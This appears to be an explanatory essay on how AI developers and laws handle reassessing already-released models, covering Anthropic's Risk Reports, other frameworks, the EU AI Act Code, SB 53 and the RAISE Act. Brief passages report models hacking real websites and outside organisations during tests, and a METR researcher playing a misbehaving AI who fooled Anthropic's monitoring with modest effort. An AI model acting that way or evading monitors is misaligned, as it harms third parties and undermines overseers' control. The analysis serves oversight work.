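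If the baseline for assessing risk is reset with each release, a large increase in total risk can go unnoticed. If each new model raises total risk by 10%, each increase may look acceptable, but after ten releases the total is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk can grow exponentially in this way and opposes approving a developer's open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines.

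A competitor's release can also affect the safeguards on existing models. According to Williams and colleagues, as of October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to remain more protective than the other developer and not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

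The argument for relaxing safeguards is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can easily use another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure how capable or well protected a competitor's model is. Even if the company is right about both, weaker safeguards would expose its own users to more accidents, because most of them won't have switched to the competitor. A company that relaxed the safeguards on a model already in service could therefore increase its total risk while reporting a small marginal risk.

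An old model's marginal risk doesn't always shrink when more capable models are released. If the newer models are much harder to misuse, a criminal may prefer an old open-weight model with its refusals removed. The newer models are then not a real substitute, and most of the harm the old model enables might not happen without it.

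## How often do developers reassess models they have already released?

Anthropic promises to report every three to six months on the risks from all its publicly deployed models. The other large developers mostly promise a new assessment when they train or change a model, although Microsoft has also set a six-month interval. Anthropic's reports so far focus on its newest models, and its argument for the older ones is mainly that they are less capable.

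### From three months to six

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, called for a full assessment each time effective compute grew fourfold and after three months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency counts as a ninefold increase. The three-month rule matters more for a model whose training is over.

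In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company argued that the delay had produced better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months. It added in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods.

Three days hardly matter. More worryingly, Anthropic admitted in the same disclosure that some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, a test that omits techniques people already use is out of date as soon as it finishes, which is a fair argument for running fewer, better rounds of testing. The drawback is that a new enhancement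 can go unmeasured for twice as long.

The 2023 policy had also included a sixfold safety margin in scale between the tested model and the dangerous level. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, then dropped the number because nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Davidson and colleagues' figures suggest that six was too small, since many single enhancements improved results on at least some tests by more than a sixfold increase in scale would.

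### What does the current policy promise?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which cover the company's models as a group. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the reports and adjusts the dates.

| Version | When Anthropic must act | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of enhancements | A round of tests |
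| 2.0 (October 2024) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of enhancements | A round of tests |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Every three to six months | A report on all models in public service when it comes out |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months | A report on all models in public service on a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier |

Anthropic promised tests in the early versions of its policy, but in the current version it promises a report. For each model in scope, it must present test results, any other relevant evidence, and the safeguards in place, and discuss how well those safeguards work. It must also estimate the remaining risk in absolute terms, not only relative to other companies' models. But the policy doesn't require the test results to be new, and Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It could therefore meet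 the requirement for a two-year-old model by citing the original tests and explaining why they still apply.

Anthropic published its August 2026 report on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier. The report therefore covered Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had retired on August 5, but not Claude Opus 5, which came out after July 15. Opus 4.5 was in service for both the February and August reports and should retire in January 2027, before the six-month deadline for the next one. If Anthropic keeps to six months between reports, the long end of its range, a typical Claude model will probably be in service for two reports over about fourteen months.

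The 30-day allowance also adds to the longest possible wait. If a company publishes every six months and each report describes the situation a month before publication, the latest report can be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. A model released the day after a coverage date could wait seven months for its first Risk Report. Until then, readers would have to rely on its system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model.

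It's also unclear whether the policy, which covers "publicly deployed models," applies to models that only a reseller still offers. For example, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3 Haiku from its own platforms by July 15, but Amazon was still serving it.

### What can trigger an earlier update?

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis only for new models. It must do so when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has analysed.

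A powerful new scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger an update, and neither does a newly published jailbreak or a serious incident. But Anthropic promises to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks by hiring people to attempt them, rewarding people who report weaknesses, and gathering intelligence about misuse. It also promises to track noteworthy changes to its safeguards, usually for the next report. So it reviews the safeguard term in the four-factor product almost continuously, but reassesses the capability term of an existing model only on a schedule.

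Even for new models, it can be disputed when a risk discussion is due. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critic's post, argues that the company missed a deadline under version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic had given its launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before announcing the model, and the critic counts that as a public release, a term the policy didn't define. That reading is reasonable on safety grounds, since an attacker could get in through one of those partners before a public launch, but a company could also reasonably take "public" to mean available to the general public.

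Anthropic published a separate analysis of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In May it revised the rule on such updates.

### How does the August report treat older models?

Most of the argument about misalignment (an AI acting against its developers' intentions) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and doesn't plan to release. The argument begins on page 17. The part headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" begins on page 75 and is about a page long, which is enough space for an argument about the older models as a group, but not for new test results on each of them.

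Anthropic has extended conclusions about one model to others before. In a 2025 pilot report, it analysed Claude Opus 4 and applied the conclusion to Opus 4.1 after comparing the two. In February 2026, it argued that the risk of "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. If a company's strongest model can't do something dangerous, its weaker models probably can't either.

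A careful test of this year's best model can put an upper limit on what last year's model can do with this year's tools, without anyone retesting the older model. Testers examine the newest model with current scaffolds and elicitation, the same tools people would use on an older model. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do.

But the argument works only for what the strongest model can't do. If it could do something dangerous and safeguards are what keep the risk down, its low risk reveals little about an older model with weaker safeguards. An example with invented numbers shows the problem:

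| | Newest model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Chance of success per attempt** | **0.001** | **0.004** |

The older model is less than half as capable, yet an attempt to misuse it is four times as likely to succeed.

The table of contents in Anthropic's February report lists separate parts for models under "ASL-2" and "ASL-3" protection, the company's names for two sets of safeguards. ASL-3, the stronger set, adds filters that are hard to evade, access controls and tighter security for the weights. If a model has only the weaker set, the argument that it is safe has to rest on what it can't do, and later enhancements could give it those capabilities. New capability tests would therefore be most useful for these models.

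Comparison is also weaker evidence about misalignment, because a less capable model isn't always better behaved. Anthropic also draws on experience, and one of its supporting claims in the August report is that its record with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Months of ordinary use provide evidence, particularly about behaviour that would show up often, but less about behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, which the August report treats as a separate risk.

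System cards for new models sometimes add a little evidence about older ones. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on several hacking tests. A company that reran the older model for such a comparison, using the newer model's scaffold and budget, would reassess it with little extra work, whereas copying the old score would provide no new evidence.

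### Which risks do the reports leave out?

Risk Reports focus on misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it removed the references to cyber operations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that cyber had never been a formal category, only a capability "under active assessment". They suggest that the company may no longer expect cyberattacks to be catastrophic.

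Anthropic tests a model's hacking ability when it releases the model, but doesn't treat hacking as a core risk in the report that reassesses every model in service. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd even if hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission is especially unfortunate for frozen models, since hacking is probably the dangerous ability most likely to improve after release.

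### What has changed Anthropic's verdicts?

Anthropic's estimates of misalignment risk have gone up since February:

| Assessment | Anthropic's verdict on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk Report (February 2026) | Very low |
| Mythos Preview analysis (April 2026) | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report (August 2026) | Low |

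The pilot used the narrower term "sabotage risk", so its conclusion isn't fully comparable with the others. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Fable 5.1 system card keeps the "low" rating and attributes it to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed how models had behaved during hacking tests.

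According to Mowshowitz, one of those discoveries was that a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an Anthropic evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when an accident at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of past runs. Neither a fixed interval nor a new model prompted the review, and another company's accident isn't among the triggers in Anthropic's policy.

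The August report also disclosed a lapse in safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Finding the lapse required checking whether the filters were on, which retesting the models' abilities wouldn't have done.

These cases are the best evidence that repeated reports do some good. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk within six months and disclosed problems it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but came to value them for that reason. However, neither the new rating nor the discovery about the filters depended on retesting an old model, so they don't show how often a retest would change an old model's risk assessment.

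### Who checks the reports?

Williams and Freund's main worry about the new reports was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and leaves information important for judging the risk out of the public report. That threshold is high, requiring either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

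Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the rewrite. Their main concern had been that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but they thought it was better for Anthropic to be open about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

Anthropic's April 2026 revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request an external review. Mowshowitz notes that the trust hadn't used this power for the August report. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose each redaction. At the same time, it narrowed the group guaranteed to see the complete text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

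The most substantial outside checks have come from METR, and they went beyond what the policy required. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report didn't adequately support its claim about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. This criticizes Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't imply that the risk was high. METR published two versions of the review in May, the second written to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. An outside review can therefore improve the assessment of a model already in use, although this one arrived more than two months after the report.

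METR re-examined the same subject in the autumn, using a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about how close the models were to that level. For a model that will stay in service for another year, how close it is to a warning level may matter more than whether its risk is currently low, because it bears on how much safety margin is left.

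Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. This is better than self-reporting, but the public has to trust both organisations' judgement of evidence it can't see.

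Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a more limited review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. They expected different terms for later work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's and give up its veto over their reports.

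Evaluators with such access can test things that they can't test from a written report. METR's June 2026 progress report describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the researcher's notes would have given the plan away almost immediately if the monitors had been able to read them. This kind of evidence is about the systems around the models, so it can go out of date whenever Anthropic changes its software.

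Delay is a harder problem. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after that. The delay matters less for models that remain in use, because METR's findings still applied to every Claude model that had been public in July and hadn't yet been retired, as long as the tools and safeguards around it stayed much the same.

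### What do other developers promise?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* found that the leading developers mostly tie reassessment to training, and the developers' 2025 frameworks largely support this finding. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed since.

Microsoft made the clearest promise to check how later enhancements affect released models. Its February 2025 framework provides for screening covered models at least every six months to see what progress in fine-tuning and tools has added to their abilities. A model that shows frontier-level abilities then gets a deeper assessment. In one respect this goes further than Anthropic's current rule, which requires only a report, not a test. Outsiders can confirm that Microsoft runs these tests only if it publishes dated results for models it has already released.

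OpenAI's April 2025 framework bases reassessment on changes rather than a fixed schedule. It calls for a new assessment if a significant change in how people can use an existing model makes the old assessment no longer applicable. Such changes could include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding major features. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the best scaffolds available at the time, but the framework's examples of changes don't include a better scaffold that somebody else builds later, since OpenAI hasn't changed anything.

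Under Meta's 2025 framework, evaluators also account for the tools an attacker could find, but they test models around the end of training. This timing is a serious limitation for a company that has released many open-weight models.

Google DeepMind started with a schedule much like Anthropic's. In May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its 2025 framework relies more on alert thresholds, which sit below the level of ability the company considers dangerous. They should be low enough that a model sets off the alert before it could reach the dangerous level by the next round of tests:

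alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ expected growth between tests

AISI estimates that time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, which means they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 in six months. If a model became dangerous at a time horizon of 12 hours, the alert would have to trigger at about 5 hours to give six months' warning. But that trend describes successive new models. A frozen model can improve in a single jump, as when AISI's larger token budget raised time horizons six- or sevenfold. A model measured at 2.5 hours on the small budget would not trigger a 5-hour alert, although a sixfold increase would take it to 15 hours. Google DeepMind's framework allows for more frequent tests or a lower threshold if progress uses up the margin, but this depends on someone noticing the progress.

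*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Anthropic's grade applies to its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which included a commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version would probably lose marks for dropping that commitment and gain some for the Risk Reports. The grades measure only what companies have written down, so a developer with a poor framework could still be retesting its old models every month without telling anyone.

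## What does the law require after a model is released?

In the European Union, a developer may have to reassess an advanced model whose weights haven't changed if new tools, new uses or an incident undermine the original assessment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two American state laws on the most advanced models, don't require this. They require public risk reports only for new or substantially modified models. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

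The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks from their development, release and use, and report serious incidents. The Act sets no date for repeating the assessment, though its preamble says providers should keep assessing risks throughout a model's life.

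A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. The Act still applies to them if they offer such models in the EU, but they can show compliance in other ways, and the Code's deadlines don't bind them.

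### When must a developer update its assessment?

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer therefore writes its own expiry conditions, and could say, for example, that the explanation fails if anyone gets the model to complete a certain hacking task. The chapter doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be, and a vague list would be much less useful.

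The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have "materially undermined" its explanation. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (such as its access to tools) have changed materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more computation per question.
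- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

This is much broader than the training events that prompt reassessment under most company policies. Weaker safeguards aren't on the list, but they are grounds for reviewing a company's whole safety framework and would also undermine most explanations.

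If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish any update the change requires before offering the new version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. New tests would take up much of that time, since the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation.

An update must contain the results of a full risk assessment, but the developer needn't repeat any part of the earlier one that is "still appropriate". An update on a frozen model could therefore rely partly on old tests. If the developer runs new tests, it must use state-of-the-art elicitation. It must also match the scaffolds it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. A retest in 2026 with the scaffold from 2025 would usually not meet these requirements.

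Signatories also promise to run lighter tests between updates, at trigger points they choose themselves. These can depend on time, user access or computation per question. Signatories monitor the model until they stop offering it, and give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They review their safety framework every 12 months, but this review covers the company's procedures and doesn't require a new test of each model.

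### Does the six-month rule cover an unchanged model?

For models among a developer's most capable on the market, the AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

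The first exception is better read as no longer covering a frozen model once it gets a powerful new scaffold. A developer could argue that the exception always covers a frozen model because the weights determine what it can do, but the chapter's examples of changed capabilities or affordances include additional tools and more computation, neither of which affects the weights. However, a developer has to look for changes to know whether the exception still applies, and one that runs no new tests will have little evidence of any.

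The third exception allows an argument like Anthropic's, that an older model is safe because a more capable one is. The older model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date benchmarks. There must also be no known difference between them, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. This second condition addresses the argument's main weakness, since a less capable model with poor safeguards wouldn't qualify.

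The six-month rule may stop applying to a model before its first update is due. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, so its first update would have been due in early February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and could argue that GPT-5 was no longer among its most capable models. The chapter doesn't define how many models belong in that group. GPT-5 may therefore have gone its entire 16 months in service without a scheduled update, though the five triggers would still have applied.

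An old model might stop being classified as a systemic-risk model. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a frozen model falls behind as new ones appear. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Their proposal would save a lot of work on harmless models, but it could also exempt an old model just as better scaffolds were making it more dangerous. Under the current threshold, a frozen model would stay covered because its training compute doesn't change.

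### Models released before August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives enforcement start dates of 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

Many API models will be shut down before the 2027 deadline. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models covered by the systemic-risk duties. All three came out before the August 2025 cut-off, and the last to shut down, o3, is due to do so in December 2026. Unless a reseller or a private customer keeps one running, their developers won't have to meet the deadline for these models. GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off, had to comply from the start.

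The August 2027 deadline matters more for models with open weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and people will probably still be running copies of it when the deadline arrives.

The Code also lets a developer use a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 as a reference model, even if that model never went through the full assessment. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If the older model has become more dangerous without anyone noticing, the developer may wrongly exempt newer models by comparing them with it. Once a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

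In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 to 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists eleven changes and finds that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had been in force for almost a year by then, so this finding covers them.

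### What do California and New York require?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

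| Duty under SB 53 | When it applies | Does it require a new assessment of an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | On releasing a new or substantially modified model | No |
| Review the company's safety framework | At least once a year | No, the review covers procedures |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No, the developer summarises whatever assessments it has made |
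| Report critical safety incidents | Usually within 15 days | No, a report is enough |

California's recurring duties do not require companies to reassess released models regularly. A company could review its framework every year, decide that its procedures are sound, and never retest a model it released in 2025. The internal-use summaries cover a company's own use of models, such as having them write its code, and go to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public.

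SB 53 also leaves it to developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. One company might count a major new scaffold as a modification while another counts only new weights.

SB 53 could still lead to reassessments indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law. If a developer promises in its framework to retest released models every six months, skipping a test breaks the law. This doesn't apply to promises the developer makes only in a separate policy. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

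New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The new version closely follows SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a model released before 2027 isn't automatically excluded. But developers don't have to reassess a model just because the law covers it.

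The most important difference for frozen models may be which agency administers the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department might use that power to clarify when a new scaffold makes a model "substantially modified". Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), which is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

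### One model, one new scaffold

Suppose a developer releases a model in mid-2025 and never changes its weights. At release, the model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes. The developer would consider it dangerous if it could complete three-hour tasks, and bases its safety argument on that gap. In 2026, a new scaffold lets the model complete four-hour tasks. Assume that the model is large enough for all three laws to apply and that the developer has signed the EU's Code.

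| Law | The developer launches the scaffold | Somebody else publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, model released in June 2025 | No update due before August 2027 | No update due before August 2027 |
| EU, model released on August 7, 2025 | Update due before launch | Update due within a reasonable time after the developer finds out |
| California | New report only if the developer counts the result as a substantially modified model | No new report |
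| New York | No duty in 2026; similar to California from January 2027 | No duty in 2026; no new report from January 2027 |

A two-month difference in release date therefore determines whether the EU's rules require any new assessment in 2026. However, if the developer also has newer models covered by the Code, the increased risk from its older model might be grounds for reviewing its safety framework, because the relevant clause refers to "at least one of their models". That review would cover the developer's procedures, though a sensible reviewer would also ask about the older model.

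The developer might not need to update its report if the improvement were small. If the scaffold took the model only from 40 minutes to an hour, for example, the safety argument would still hold. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment, so a developer that left a large margin at release should have fewer updates to make.

When somebody else builds the scaffold, the developer has to find out about it. The Code's examples of monitoring include watching software repositories and setting up public leaderboards. These would probably detect a publicised scaffold like Nvidia's for Claude Opus 5, but they wouldn't detect one that a criminal group kept to itself, at least until it caused an incident.

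In California, the developer's next internal-use summary could cover its own use of the scaffold if the company had assessed the risk from that use. If a customer used the same model and scaffold to attack a hospital, the developer might have to report a critical safety incident, but only after the attack.

### Open weights and companies that modify them

The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A signatory that releases an open model with systemic risk must still send a Model Report, and the model's safeguards must be robust enough for an open release, including against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

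The Code fits open weights less well after release. Monitoring, as the Code defines it, ends when the developer stops making the model available, so a developer could take down the download page and stop monitoring while thousands of people continued to use their copies. The Code also lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but neither would affect those copies.

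A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider with its own duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Very few modifications come close, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Someone who only builds a scaffold doesn't modify the model at all. The people most likely to make old open weights more capable therefore have no duty under these rules to assess the result, and it is up to the original developer to notice the change in capability.

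California's law leaves a similar gap. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer of a large open-weight model must publish a transparency report at release. But the law counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, which excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

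### What has the EU enforced so far?

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Its spokesman mentioned this power in September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

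So far the office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Monitoring is the most relevant of these to reassessment, because it is how a developer would learn that an old Model Report is no longer accurate.

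In the best-known case, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The incidents began in the companies' own tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. Even if the Commission wins that argument, the case is about testing, so it may do little to clarify when a developer must reassess a model that has been on sale for a year.

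No fine, forced withdrawal, or updated Model Report on an unchanged model appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public updates is weak evidence that developers aren't updating their reports, because updates go to the AI Office and signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, for example, could have filed several updates on GPT-5 without the public knowing.

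The AI Office may also struggle to notice when a developer has failed to update an assessment. When the chairs finished their work in 2025, they warned that nobody at the office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI, and recommended a dedicated unit and a safety staff of 100. Without people to track new scaffolds and jailbreaks, the office would depend largely on developers to report that their own assessments were out of date.

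## Should a risk assessment expire, and what should prompt a new one?

A risk assessment should lapse when a condition it depends on stops being true. It should also have an end date in case nobody notices, since without an end date nobody has a reason to look for changes. The conditions matter more than the date, because a short expiry period for every model would use up a lot of testers' time, often to confirm what they already knew.

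### The case against expiry

On the same inputs, a frozen model gives the same answers with the same probabilities, so every month of use without serious harm is another test of the same weights. If the chance of serious harm in one conversation is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations in a row without any is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each conversation has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* conversations are all harmless falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* harmless conversations, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. That limit is three in a million after a million harmless conversations and three in a billion after a billion.

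Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion trials without a failure. A popular chatbot can have that many conversations while it is in service, but no team of testers could run that many before release. Safety engineers in other industries count operating experience as evidence, so an expiry rule would discount a model's assessment just as the evidence for it was becoming strong.

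Newer models also probably account for most of the total risk, because they have more users and can do more damage. At AISI's estimated rate of progress in hacking, the best model of 16 months ago now has about a tenth of the leading model's time horizon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for "frontier" systems, which it defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many API models would pass that limit while still in service.

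Reassessing old models takes time away from assessing new ones, and few people can do the work. Participants at a workshop of 22 experts described by Jackson and colleagues worried that AI evaluation and risk modelling both had too few resources to keep up with new risks. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of comments on a single published safety case. A company that commissioned a similar review every six months for each of ten models in service would need about 80 person-months a year, or nearly seven people working full time. Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024 partly because frequent tests were taking time from better methods.

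An end date can also mislead people. Customers may treat an assessment marked "valid until June" as a guarantee until June, although a new jailbreak could make it wrong in March.

### Which objections survive?

The 3/*n* rule works only if future conversations resemble past ones. Suppose a model has had a billion harmless conversations, and then 1% of its use moves to a new kind of agent that causes serious harm once in a thousand runs. The average risk is now 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. That is more than 3,000 times the limit of three in a billion that the record seemed to establish, even though the record was accurate for the conversations it covered. Barrett and colleagues doubt that outside testing could ever establish one-in-a-billion safety, partly because the statistical assumptions may not hold.

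A record also includes only the harms that somebody noticed. Anthropic learned that three break-ins had occurred during its own tests only when it reviewed old logs. A good record can also weaken the oversight that helped produce it. Barrett and colleagues expect people to check an AI system less as they come to trust it and, for the sake of speed, to give it more freedom to act.

A model's record of safe use is good evidence about common, visible mistakes, such as wrong answers to everyday medical questions, if its uses haven't changed much, but it is poor evidence about rare attacks or new permissions.

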